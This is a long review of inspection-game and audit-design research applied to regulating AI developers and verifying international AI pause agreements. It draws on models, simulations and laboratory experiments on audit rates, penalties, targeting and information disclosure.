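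Predictable inspections also work only if violations last long enough for the inspector to find them. As compliance becomes more volatile, the cost of enforcing it with inspections on fixed dates grows without limit, while the cost of random inspections falls if the regulator can commit to them. A regulator that cannot credibly commit to random inspections can still usefully inspect on published dates, but mainly for matters that leave lasting evidence, such as whether a developer ran and recorded a required test.

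### Moving violators to a closely watched group

An inspector can also base how often it audits a developer on that developer's record. The economist Winston Harrington modeled this in 1988 to explain why firms seemed to comply quite well with environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, describes Harrington's rule and then improves on it.

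Harrington's inspector divides firms into an ordinary group, with few audits and light penalties, and a target group, with frequent audits and heavy penalties. If an audit finds a firm in violation, the firm moves to the target group, and it can return only after an audit finds it in compliance. The rule works only because firms know it.

The following example simplifies the earlier payoffs by assuming that audits find every violation. The developer gains 10 from a violation, and the law caps the penalty at 12. The developer values a payoff in the next round at 0.9 times the same payoff now. In the ordinary group, the audit rate is 10% and there is no fine. In the target group, the audit rate is 50%, the fine is 12, and a developer returns to the ordinary group after one clean audit.

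In the ordinary group, the developer violates because it risks only a transfer. In the target group, a violation gains 10 and has an expected fine of 6, so a developer that thought only about the current round would violate there too. But a far-sighted developer also wants to get out. Write *V* for the value of being in the ordinary group and *W* for the value of being in the target group and complying there. Then

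*V* = 10 + 0.9(0.9*V* + 0.1*W*), and

*W* = 0.9(0.5*V* + 0.5*W*).

These give *V* = 85.9 and *W* = 70.3. If a developer in the target group violated for one round and then complied again, it would get 10 − 6 + 0.9 × 70.3 = 67.3, which is less than 70.3. So it complies in the target group until an audit releases it, and then violates again.

In each round, 10% of developers in the ordinary group enter the target group and 50% of those in the target group leave. The two flows balance when one-sixth of developers are in the target group, so one-sixth comply at any time. The average audit rate is (5/6 × 10%) + (1/6 × 50%) = 16.7%. A uniform lottery at the same rate would carry an expected fine of 2 and deter nobody. It would need an audit rate of 10/12, or 83.3%, to deter everyone.

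The uniform lottery is a weak standard of comparison, however. With the same number of audits, the inspector could follow Lazear's approach and announce an 83.3% audit rate for a named fifth of the developers. This would deter 20% of all developers, more than in the Harrington example. But the example doesn't use the best rates for Harrington's rule. The next table compares several ways of using the same number of audits.

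| Rule (16.7% of developers audited per round) | Share complying |
|---|---|
| Uniform lottery | 0% |
| Harrington's rule, audit rates of 10% and 50% | 16.7% |
| A named fifth at 83.3%, no audits for the rest | 20% |
| Harrington's rule, audit rates of 11.1% and 33.3% | 25% |
| Random transfer of 28% to the target group, audit rate of 41% there | 41% |

(The rates in the third and fourth rows leave the developer exactly indifferent, so in practice they would have to be slightly higher.)

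The last row shows Friesen's improvement. Developers in the ordinary group violate anyway, so auditing them only confirms what the inspector already knows. She has the inspector move developers to the target group at random without auditing them, and release them only after a clean audit. In the original example, random transfers at 10% would leave behaviour unchanged and halve the number of audits. With these payoffs, the method can get at most 64% of developers to comply, because at that point every developer leaves the ordinary group after a single round.

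The more economical versions also depend more on patience. With audit rates of 10% and 50%, developers in the target group comply as long as they value the next round at least 0.61 times as much as the current one. With rates of 11.1% and 33.3%, that figure must be at least 0.9. A company that believes the next few months will decide a race with its rivals may care very little about the round after that. In Cason and Gangadharan's (2006) laboratory experiment, *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, compliance responded less sharply than Harrington's model predicts.

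### Why this is a poor bargain for catastrophic violations

Harrington's rule rewards a developer for complying in the target group by returning it to the ordinary group, where it can violate at little risk. This reward motivates compliance only if the inspector tolerates violations in the ordinary group. That may be acceptable for pollution whose harm is proportional to its amount, since reducing violations by a quarter then prevents about a quarter of the harm.

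It is much less acceptable if one violation could cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are 16 developers and each violation has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe (an invented figure). If all of them violate in every round, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten rounds is 80%. With Harrington's rule at 10% and 50%, it is 74%, and with the random transfers in the last row of the table, it is 62%. A developer's record also comes too late to help if its first violation causes the catastrophe.

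Friesen points out that targeting has no advantage when the goal is for every firm to comply all the time. Adjusting the audit rates does not change this. A firm that always complies loses nothing by being moved to the target group, so the inspector has to deter violations in the ordinary group with the current round's penalty alone. In the example, that requires an 83.3% audit rate, the same as in a uniform lottery.

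This conclusion changes if the target group is unpleasant even for developers that comply. Suppose the fine of 12 also applies in the ordinary group, and a stay in the target group costs a compliant developer 20, for example because the regulator has to approve each release. A developer caught violating then loses 12 + 0.9 × 20 = 30, and an audit rate of 33.3% in the ordinary group is enough to deter it. If audits are always accurate, no developer enters the target group, so the inspector never has to carry out the extra audits there. But a developer wrongly found in violation would also lose 30, so the regulator would need to offer developers a reliable way to appeal.

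For the most dangerous violations, an inspector should set the ordinary audit rate high enough to deter a first offence, and add burdens for developers with a bad record. Harrington's version is better suited to frequent, minor breaches, such as late or incomplete paperwork, where the regulator can tolerate some of them.

### What developers infer from missed audits

All of these rules assume that developers know how often the inspector can audit. A new agency may have too few auditors, and developers may learn this only from experience. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models an inspector that is either "constrained", with a low fixed audit rate, or "functioning", and able to raise its rate with more effort. The firm does not know which type it faces. Some firms always comply, while strategic firms violate when they expect to benefit. Firms observe whether an audit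 takes place, audits sometimes miss violations, and a detected violation ends the relationship.

"Silence" in this model means that no audit took place. An audit that finds nothing is different because it at least shows that the inspector can carry one out. In one of Lukyanov's numerical examples, a constrained inspector audits 2% of the time, and a functioning one audits 20% of the time with low effort or 80% with high effort. The firm starts out thinking the two types are equally likely. If it expects high effort from a functioning inspector, it expects an audit with probability 41%. After one period without an audit, it thinks the inspector is constrained with probability 83%, and the audit probability it expects drops to 15%, below the 22% needed to deter the firm in a single period.

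This can create what Lukyanov calls a capacity trap, in which strategic firms violate the rules even though a functioning inspector is already making its maximum effort. Greater determination cannot help the inspector because firms doubt its capacity, not its willingness. Each further missed audit increases that doubt.

The model is more informative about the direction of this effect than its speed. A firm that values the future may keep complying long after the expected audit rate falls below 22%, because detection would end a profitable relationship. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits leads to the trap in every equilibrium, provided the firm is not already too likely to be one that always complies. But in the same example, the proof requires 61 missed audits in a row if firms value the next period half as much as the current one, and 575 if they value it nine-tenths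 as much. The trap could begin much sooner, but the proof does not show when.

A clean audit can undo much of the damage from a missed one. After one missed audit, a clean one lowers the firm's estimate of the chance that the inspector is constrained from 83% to 11%, again assuming high effort. But a clean audit also makes the inspector more confident that the firm always complies, which can weaken the inspector's reason to keep auditing. A run of clean audits therefore does not guarantee lasting deterrence.

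Spending on an agency's worst periods may therefore help more than spending on its best ones. Suppose a reform raises the constrained inspector's audit rate from 2% to 15% and lowers the functioning inspector's top rate from 80% to 67%. Firms still expect an average rate of 41% at the start, but after one missed audit they expect 29.5%, compared with 15% without the reform. Deterrence requires 22%. A guaranteed minimum number of auditors, or an agreement to borrow staff from another agency, might have this effect.

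Developers that see only their own records may also lose confidence in an inspector that is keeping its promise. At an audit rate of 31.25% per round, a developer has a 22% chance of going four rounds without an audit. If the regulator publishes only the violations it finds, a developer in this position won't learn of other developers' clean audits. Publishing the number of audits completed in each round, including those that found nothing, would show every developer that audits are still taking place.

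## Simulations and calibrated models for AI audits

A few researchers have built audit models for AI. Some simulate companies that follow fixed cheating strategies, and others solve a game using numbers from an AI scenario or a small experiment. None of the models uses data from real audits of AI developers, so they are better at showing how an audit rule can fail than at setting an audit rate.

### Twelve rounds of reports

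In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate a company that reports one figure to a regulator every six months for six years, or 12 rounds. The timing comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires regular reports from large online platforms. The figure is a rate between 0 and 1. For an AI developer, it might be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.

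The true rate drifts slightly from round to round. The company chooses what rate to report and whether to base the report on 1,000 cases or on 100. An audit shows the regulator the true rate, and the regulator flags the report if it is off by more than

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the reported rate and *n* is the number of cases. This is the usual 95% margin for sampling error. When the reported rate is 0.5, the margin is 0.031 for 1,000 cases and 0.098 for 100.

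The benchmark compares five audit policies:

- **One-shot:** a single audit in the sixth round.
- **Periodic:** an audit every third round, four in all.
- **Random:** audits in four rounds drawn by lot.
- **Escalation:** audits in the fifth and ninth rounds. If one of them shows a gap above 0.04, the regulator audits every later round.
- **Sample floor:** the periodic schedule, but the regulator also flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases.

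The company follows one of five strategies. It can add a constant 0.05 to the true rate, report the rate from two rounds earlier, or report the highest of five noisy estimates. The fourth strategy is to add 0.05 and cut the sample to 100 cases whenever the true rate is below 0.40. The fifth is to report honestly in the rounds the company knows the regulator will audit and add 0.05 in all the others.

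The table gives the average number of rounds before detection, over 30 runs with different random numbers. Runs without detection count as 12 rounds.

| Company's strategy | One-shot | Periodic | Random | Escalation | Sample floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant misreport | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Highest of five estimates | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Old figures | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 8.7 | 6.4 |
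| Small samples | never | never | never | never | 2.0 |
| Honest only when audited | never | never | never | never | never |

Random audits find the constant misreport sooner than periodic ones, mostly because the periodic schedule starts late. The first audit always catches this strategy, but periodic audits begin in the third round, so two rounds always pass first. With four random audits in 12 rounds, the expected wait is 1.6 rounds, and the 30 runs happened to average 1.3. If the regulator audited every third round but drew the starting point at random from the first three, the average wait would be 1.0. The case for random audits therefore has to rest on how well the company can predict audits rather than on speed.

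Escalation is slower because its first audit comes in the fifth round, but it leaves less misreporting unaudited. Burnat and Davidson measure unaudited misreporting, or exposure, by multiplying the size of the misreport by the number of cases in each unaudited round and adding up the results. A constant misreport of 0.05 across 1,000 cases adds 50 per unaudited round. Periodic and random audits each leave eight rounds unaudited, for an exposure of 400, and escalation leaves four, for an exposure of 200.

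Escalation ends up using eight audits against this company while the other two policies use four, so the budgets aren't equal. Eight random audits would also leave an exposure of 200. Escalation's advantage is that it audits honest companies twice instead of four times.

The comparison also depends on the company continuing to misreport after it is caught. If it corrected its reports as soon as an audit detected the misreporting, the exposure would be about 65 with random audits, 100 with periodic audits and 200 with escalation, which reverses the ranking. A regulator that can force a correction should therefore care more about an early first audit than about many later ones.

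Honest companies can also fail the test through sampling error. In a separate check, the policies with four audits flagged between 16.5% and 19.5% of honest companies at least once in 12 rounds. A stricter test that accounts for repeated audits reduced this to 6.5% or less. But under periodic audits, the stricter test took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to detect the company that reports its highest estimate.

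### When the company knows the schedule

A company that knows the realized schedule can avoid detection under all five policies by reporting honestly in the audited rounds. Escalation does worse than periodic or random audits against this strategy because it begins only if a predictable check finds a gap. The regulator sees no gap in the fifth or ninth round, so it never escalates, and ten unaudited rounds leave an exposure of 500 instead of 400.

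Burnat and Davidson then kept the random draw private and tried two strategies that do not need the schedule. One company misreported in every round. The other guessed which four rounds the regulator would audit, reported honestly in those and misreported in the rest. The regulator caught both companies in all 30 runs, the first after an average of 1.3 rounds and the second after 2.1. Guessing lowered the exposure from 400 to 257 because the company reported honestly in four rounds. It gave almost no protection, since the company escapes only if it guesses all four rounds correctly, a 1 in 495 chance.

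However, both of these companies misreport in at least eight of the 12 rounds. A company that misreports in only one round has a two-thirds chance of escaping four random audits. The chance falls to 42% with two rounds of misreporting and 14% with four. Private random audits are therefore very good at catching habitual cheating but much weaker against a single skipped safety test before an important release. For such one-off violations, the regulator has to rely more on the penalty.

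Burnat and Davidson's private test covered only the random policy, not escalation from a private random draw, which would be the most interesting combination for AI audits. In principle, this combination should prevent the failure above, because the company would no longer know which rounds to keep clean.

### Reports based on too few cases

Auditing more often does not help against a company that shrinks its sample. In the runs testing this strategy, the true rate starts at 0.30, so the company reports on 100 cases and adds 0.05 in every round. A gap of 0.05 is well outside the margin for 1,000 cases but inside the margin for 100, so the regulator sees the gap but has to accept it as possible sampling error.

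Escalation fails here. The gap is above 0.04, so the first audit triggers the rule and the regulator audits every remaining round. It clears the company in all eight audits because the trigger uses the raw gap, while the test allows for the small sample. A deep audit adds very little if it applies the same weak test as the check that triggered it.

The sample floor solves this by treating any report on fewer than 500 cases as a violation. The regulator then catches the company at its first audit. At a reported rate of 0.5, a sample above about 384 cases is large enough to expose a gap of 0.05, so a floor of 500 leaves some margin. But the floor also flags every honest company that has only 100 cases to report. For AI developers, this might happen with a rare but dangerous kind of request, where even a large company has little data. A regulator would need some way to check how many cases existed.

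The benchmark has no payoffs, and its companies do not learn or respond to penalties. It therefore cannot show which strategy a company would choose, whether any policy deters misreporting, or what the equilibrium would be. The data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose values such as the 0.05 misreport and the tenfold cut in sample size so that the failures would appear. They did not estimate how often real platforms behave this way. The regulator also learns the true rate exactly from each audit, which is optimistic for AI because the right measure of a model's safety is often in dispute.

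### Deterring a violation and detecting one

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) specifies payoffs and examines when two rival powers could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI. It is mainly motivated by Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Under the plan, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

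In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time. If a finding reaches the other country in time, that country restarts its programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Compared with pausing, a secret advance gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. Pausing has the higher expected payoff once the chance of a timely finding exceeds 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

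In this model, findings arrive at random times at a constant rate. The weaker country needs 12 months to catch up, so a finding is useful only if it arrives within that time. A rate of 0.032 findings per month, or an average of one every 31 months, gives the required 32% chance of this. That seems like very little monitoring for such an important agreement.

At that rate, though, a country that advanced anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Likewise, at the deterrence threshold in the earlier inspection game, a developer that violated anyway would escape 75% of the time. Deterrence only requires violating to be worse than complying on average, so it can work at detection rates far below those needed to catch nearly every violation.

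The next table shows how much more monitoring it takes to make a secret advance fail, using Gan's formula and a 12-month window.

| Chance that a secret advance succeeds | Findings per month needed |
|---|---|
| 68% (just enough to deter) | 0.032 |
| 51% (the most either country would pay for) | 0.056 |
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 5% | 0.25 |

The second row comes from the cost of monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause and will not spend more than that on verifying it. In this example, the two countries would not agree to monitoring that caught much more than half of secret advances. They could still have a stable agreement, as long as both governments see the payoffs as Gan describes them.

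That condition is a weak point. Gan chose the national payoffs, the risks behind them and the monitoring cost as illustrations, and says there is no evidence to guide estimates of how much countries value survival and strategic control. The 12-month catch-up time is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. The results are sensitive to these choices. If a successful secret advance were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require 0.058 findings per month, which is more than either country would pay for, and the agreement would fail from the start.

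The rate also counts findings, not audits. If each inspection had a 20% chance of finding a secret programme (an invented figure), 0.032 findings per month would require about two randomly timed inspections per year. With an 80% chance, it would require about one every two years. The model assumes every finding is true, so it does not address how to treat false alarms.

Gan's main result is that the required rate rises during the pause. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, and the rate needed for deterrence rises from 0.032 to 0.045 and then 0.067. In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. If two rivals have equal computing power and one is six months behind, it can catch up in only 4.4 months, and deterring it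 takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the start.

Something similar probably applies to companies. If a developer gets most of the benefit of skipping a test within a few weeks of release, and a penalty cannot take that benefit away, an audit a year later may find the violation without having deterred it. Audits would then have to become more frequent as development speeds up.

A finding also deters only if the other side will act on it. When Gan replaces the illustrative risks with the much higher ones from the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race becomes so dangerous that the leading country would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly. Until then, no amount of monitoring deters a secret advance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce international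 AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection and does not specify what response would deter a violation.

### What the auditor gains

Inspectors respond to payoffs too, and two models of AI audits suggest that paying them for the violations they find can work badly. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the auditor counts fines as income. The game concerns machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of people's data from a trained model after they ask for deletion. Thorough deletion makes the model less accurate, so the company is tempted to do it less thoroughly. The auditor chooses how many tests to run, and each test is more likely to detect a violation when the deletion is poor.

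In the main version of the model, *m* tests detect a violation with probability 1 − e^(−*mε*), where *ε* measures how weak the deletion is. If the fine is 20 and a test costs 1, the auditor's net revenue is highest at ln(20*ε*)/*ε* tests. This is about 7.4 tests when *ε* is 0.14, but only 4.6 when *ε* is 0.5. The auditor runs fewer tests on the worse offender because its violation is easier to detect, but the probability of detection still rises from 64% to 90%.

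This leads to what Lin and colleagues call an audit paradox. When more people ask for deletion, thorough deletion reduces the model's accuracy more, so the company deletes less thoroughly. If fines are high enough, the auditor then runs fewer tests. In simulations with a fine of 20, the number of tests starts to fall once requests cover more than 4.5% of the training data. Fewer audits can therefore accompany worse compliance, and a regulator that judged an industry by how often it was audited could draw the wrong conclusion.

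Lin and colleagues also compare keeping the number of tests secret with announcing it. Announcing always makes the auditor better off by its own standards, because it could announce the number it would have chosen in secret and would pick a different number only if it preferred the result. But compliance can rise or fall. An auditor that cares mostly about net revenue announces fewer tests and accepts weaker deletion, while one that gives enough weight to compliance announces more.

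In the simulations, announcing the number of tests raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563% compared with secrecy. This figure is weak evidence about frontier AI because the payoff includes fines, and because Lin and colleagues set the model's key parameter using a classifier with 7,850 parameters trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. They also point out that the model fits reports of rising audits in some European countries and less frequent ones in China, but many other explanations would also fit.

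*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a government that requires AI companies to buy oversight from competing, licensed private regulators. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good methods for testing advanced systems. Companies see this choice before deciding how safely to work, and those that expect good oversight may work safely as a result.

If the government pays regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, a good regulator that deters every company from being unsafe collects nothing. In the model, a good regulator loses 1 on its investment before any government payment, while a poor one breaks even. Under a bounty, a regulator therefore does better by providing poor oversight, and companies then have no reason to be safe.

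This is almost the opposite of Tsebelis's game, where a larger reward for each catch lowers the violation rate, because his inspector and offender choose without seeing each other's decisions. An inspector that secretly improves its audits can still catch offenders by surprise, but if companies can see the improvement first, they adjust before the inspector gains anything from it. AI developers will usually have a fair idea of how capable their auditor is, especially if they hire it themselves, as the Illinois law requires.

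Instead of a bounty, Bova and colleagues propose paying every regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Suppose the payment is 3 and the government discovers half of all misses. A good regulator that invests 1 and deters every company earns 3 − 1 = 2, while a poor one earns 1.5 on average, so investing is more profitable. This is no longer true if the government discovers fewer than a third of misses. The government must therefore be able to check some cases itself, for example through random deep audits of companies that a private auditor has already cleared.

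Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments can also lead to overregulation, where companies slow down even though the risks are low. Their results come from simulated populations of companies and regulators that copy successful strategies, not from observations of a real market for AI oversight.

### The least watched route

These models give the violator only a few ways to cheat, but a real developer or government can switch to whichever one inspectors watch least. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, apply this argument to agreements on large-scale AI. They divide verification into four tasks:

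- checking that models and their outputs were produced as declared
- checking the results of evaluations
- accounting for all use of known data centres
- making sure that nobody has hidden data centres

They argue that the whole system detects violations roughly as well as it performs its weakest task. Suppose inspectors would detect 90%, 80%, 60% and 20% of violations in these four areas. The average is 62.5%, but a violator that knows the figures will build a hidden data centre and face a 20% chance of detection. Raising the first figure from 90% to 99% would not change that chance. The company that shrinks its sample in the benchmark exploits the same weakness, because it could still report on too few cases even if all 12 rounds were audited.

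As a remedy, Baker and colleagues propose several layers of verification, each covering all four tasks. They describe six, including security features in AI chips, devices that monitor data traffic between chips, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. If six independent layers each had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it 88% of the time. However, the layers are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, a violator that can keep its employees quiet weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Several of the technical layers also need years of development before inspectors could rely on them.

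Proposals like this one cover inspection methods in much more detail than inspection frequency. Baker and colleagues base their report on existing research, 18 expert interviews and their own technical analysis. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes physical inspections to count chips and repeated computations to confirm what the chips were used for, and it assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to evade these checks. Gan's game gives at least a rough monitoring rate for Plan A, but it does not specify whether inspectors should choose sites at random or follow warning signs. An inspection plan based on the least-watched-route argument would also need the chance of detection for each kind of violation. Measuring those chances would require exercises in which a friendly team tries to hide violations from the inspectors.

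## Laboratory experiments on audit rules

A regulator can't see the violations its audits miss, so it has trouble telling whether an audit rule deters violations. In a laboratory, the experimenter records every choice, inspected or not, and controls what each participant knows. In some experiments, both the inspector and the inspected party are participants. In others, a computer carries out the audits and always follows its rule, so these experiments show how people respond to an inspector that can commit to a rule.

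### Penalties and audit rates

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced a laboratory design to test the paradox of penalties, the prediction that heavier penalties reduce inspections and leave violations unchanged. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two such experiments with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig.

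Participants first earned money in a quiz. For the next 30 rounds, half of them could steal from one another and the other half acted as inspectors. A thief gained 5 points from each theft and the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to check one person and earned 10 for catching a thief. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment started with the low penalty and the other with the high one, so practice alone cannot explain the difference between low-penalty and high-penalty rounds.

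| | Low penalty (6) | High penalty (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection rate, observed | Below 83% | Above 20%, but lower than with the low penalty |
| Theft rate, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft rate, observed | Above 50% | Below 50% |

Inspectors inspected less when the penalty rose, as the theory predicts, but theft also fell. With the high penalty, theft is profitable only if inspectors check fewer than 20% of people. Inspectors did not cut back that far, so theft was no longer profitable. They would have earned more by inspecting even less, because an inspection that costs 5 brings in less than 5 on average when fewer than half of people steal.

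Rauhut and Junker conclude that penalties deter because people are not fully rational. They compared the results with simulated players, some of whom misjudged what other players were doing and some of whom made random errors in their decisions. They found signs of both weaknesses in the participants. A heavier penalty would also deter if the inspector were slow to cut back its audits.

Participants played only 15 rounds at each penalty, so the experiment doesn't rule out that theft would eventually return to its old rate, as Tsebelis expected. But a regulator that audits once a year would need 15 years to complete that many rounds.

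*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for violators with bonuses for people who comply. In its game, standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. A bonus can increase violations if the inspector has to pay it. Suppose the inspector in the AI example paid 4 to every compliant developer it audited. Auditing a compliant developer would then cost it 6 instead of 2, and the equilibrium violation rate without commitment would rise from 12.5% to 30%. In the experiment, fines deterred violations, but the results for bonuses fitted the theory less well.

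Audit frequency may matter more than penalty size. Alm, Cox and Sadiraj (2019), in *Audit State Dependent Taxpayer Compliance*, ran a tax experiment in Colombia and found that compliance rose with stricter enforcement, especially when the audit rate was higher. This result counts against Becker's case for rare audits with very large penalties.

### Audits that depend on what people report

*Tax Compliance with Endogenous Audit Selection Rules* (Alm, Cronshaw and McKee, 1993) compared random tax audits with rules under which a participant's report affected their chance of an audit. These conditional rules produced far more compliance, even when the random rule audited 50% of returns. A cutoff rule worked best, but it also needed many audits, so some of its advantage may have come from auditing more people rather than choosing them better.

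Other rules in the same experiment extended an audit to past or future years after it found a violation. Cason and Gangadharan point out that extending audits to future years worked less well than extending them to past years. Participants who faced extra audits in the next two rounds could cheat until an audit caught them, then report honestly until the extra audits ended. This strategy didn't work when the extra audits covered returns they had already filed.

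Cason and Gangadharan add that looking back is often impossible in environmental regulation, because an inspector cannot measure last year's emissions. But if the law required AI developers to keep old models, test results and training logs, auditors who found one violation could also check earlier releases.

Participants in tax experiments often comply less just after a random audit, apparently because they think another one is unlikely so soon, although the chance has not changed. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after the belief that shells never land twice in the same place. A regulator that keeps audited developers in the random draw may therefore need to remind them that they can be audited again. When participants can learn to lower their risk of audit by reporting more, an audit can instead increase later compliance.

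People may also behave better when they suspect that their conduct affects the chance of an audit. Konrad, Lohse and Qari (2017), in *Compliance with Endogenous Audit Probabilities*, ran an experiment on face-to-face reporting, like that at a customs desk, in which lying had a higher expected payoff than telling the truth. Compliance rose by about 80% when the chance of an audit could depend on how participants behaved. A regulator's meetings with developers could have a similar effect if the developers believed that evasive answers might lead to a deep audit. But submitting an incomplete written report may not be as uncomfortable as lying face to face.

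Alm, Jackson and McKee, in *Audit Information Dissemination, Taxpayer Communication, and Compliance Behavior*, cite research suggesting that audits based on warning signs still need random audits alongside them to be effective. One possible reason is that a rule that flags unusual reports fails when everyone cheats in the same way. If all 16 developers leave out the same test, for example, none of their reports will look unusual.

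### Rules based on past record

Harrington's rule moves violators into a closely watched target group and lets them out after a clean audit. Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, compared it with random audits and with Friesen's version, which moves people into the target group at random. They found a trade-off between raising compliance and reducing inspections. Friesen's rule needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. Theory predicted that under Harrington's rule nobody in the ordinary group would comply and everyone in the target group would. Observed compliance was 12% in the ordinary group and 75% in the target group.

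Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's rule under a wider range of conditions, with 114 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each participant made 61 choices over seven sequences of rounds. Each sequence had a 90% chance of continuing after every round, which gave participants a reason to think ahead. A computer inspected 20% of participants in the ordinary group and fined violators 50, while in the target group it inspected 50% and fined violators 300. The experimenters varied the cost of complying and the chance that a clean inspection would release a participant from the target group.

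| Cost of complying | Chance of release after a clean inspection | Violations in the ordinary group (predicted / observed) | Violations in the target group (predicted / observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 0% / 17% | 0% / 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 100% / 73% | 0% / 22% |
| 100 | 90% | 100% / 83% | 0% / 18% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% / 86% | 100% / 49% |
| 200 | 90% | 100% / 89% | 0% / 37% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% / 90% | 100% / 81% |
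| 375 | 90% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 64% |

Participants generally violated more when the model predicted more violations, but they never switched as completely as it predicted. The rows with a cost of 200 are the best test of Harrington's idea. Complying there costs more than the expected fine of 150, so the only financial reason to comply in the target group is the chance of leaving it. The model predicts that raising that chance from 10% to 90% will cut violations from 100% to zero, but they fell only from 49% to 37%, or from 47% to 29% in the last three sequences, when participants had more experience. The promise of release increased compliance, but it accounts for only a small part of the compliance in the target group.

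A regulator that saw only the overall violation rate could miss these errors. With a cost of 200 and a 90% chance of release, about 70% of all choices were violations, close to the model's long-run prediction of 69%. Participants violated less often than predicted in the ordinary group and more often in the target group, and the two errors cancelled out. With a cost of 100 and the same chance of release, the prediction was also 69%, but participants violated only 59% of the time.

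### How much margin an audit rate needs

Cason and Gangadharan explain these results with a model in which people usually choose the better-paying option but sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when mistakes cost more. They also tested whether dislike of risk helped explain the results and found that it did not.

This kind of behaviour changes what a deterrence threshold means. At the threshold, complying and violating pay the same, so people who choose this way violate half the time. Suppose developers in the AI example behave like this, and that the chance of a violation at audit rate *a* is

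1 / (1 + e^(−(10 − 32*a*)/2)).

The 2 in this formula is an invented value that sets how prone developers are to mistakes. The table compares the result with the all-or-nothing response in the basic theory.

| Audit rate | Violations if developers never make mistakes | Violations if they sometimes do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 86% |
| 31.25% | Developers are indifferent | 50% |
| 40% | 0% | 20% |
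| 50% | 0% | 5% |

An inspector facing such developers should set audit rates well above the threshold. Audits below the threshold also deter some developers, though in the basic theory they deter nobody. That weakens Lazear's case for concentrating a small budget on a few named developers. With 20 audits among 100 developers, guaranteeing 64 named developers a 31.25% audit rate leaves about 68 violators, because half of the 64 and nearly all of the other 36 violate. A uniform 20% lottery leaves 86. The named group still does better, but by only 18 developers instead of the 64 that the basic theory predicts. Naming 50 developers and auditing them at a 40% rate would do better still, leaving about 60 violators.

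### Announcing rates and reporting results

*Audit Information Dissemination, Taxpayer Communication, and Compliance* (Alm, Jackson and McKee, 2004) reports a tax experiment on how people learn about audits. Students at the University of Tennessee, in groups of eight, earned income by sorting digits quickly and then decided how much of it to report. The tax rate was 35%, the fine was 150% of the unpaid tax, and the audit rate was 5%, 10%, 30% or 40%. Under the paper's formula, a participant who cares only about average earnings reports all income if the audit rate times the fine rate exceeds 1, and none if it is lower. With this fine, the audit rate would have to exceed 67%, so such a participant would report nothing at any of the four rates.

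Some participants received official information on how many audits had taken place in the previous round. Others could send their group one message per round, true or false, about their own experience. The 2004 paper found that these messages increased compliance, while the official information might not.

In the later version, officially announcing the audit rate raised compliance on balance, but reporting the number of audits in the previous round did not. Compliance also rose when participants said in their own messages that they had been audited or had paid their taxes, and fell when they said that they had escaped an audit or had cheated. Alm and his colleagues estimate that for each dollar the audits raised directly, about four more came from the audits' effect on other people.

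At low audit rates, honest conversation between companies may therefore weaken deterrence. If a regulator audits five of 16 developers, the other 11 can truthfully say they were not audited, and they will probably hear this from each other before official figures come out.

The published version, *Getting the word out* (Alm, Jackson and McKee 2009), found that the effect of information about past audits depends on whether people knew the audit rate before they filed. It advises tax authorities to announce rates credibly in advance and to stress the previous period's audit frequency in their annual reports. The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that reporting the number of audits did not help. The experiments therefore support announcing the rate more strongly than publishing past totals, although past totals also let outsiders check that the inspector kept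 its promise.

*Self-regulation and meta-regulation* models an industry body that oversees its members and a government that can step in. In the model, the body may announce stricter rules than it applies if outsiders can find out only afterwards how strict its oversight was, and oversight then falls to the government. Experiments supported these predictions. An AI industry body that announced its own audit rate could have the same incentive to overstate it, so the government would need a way to verify the audits while they were under way.

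### From students to AI companies

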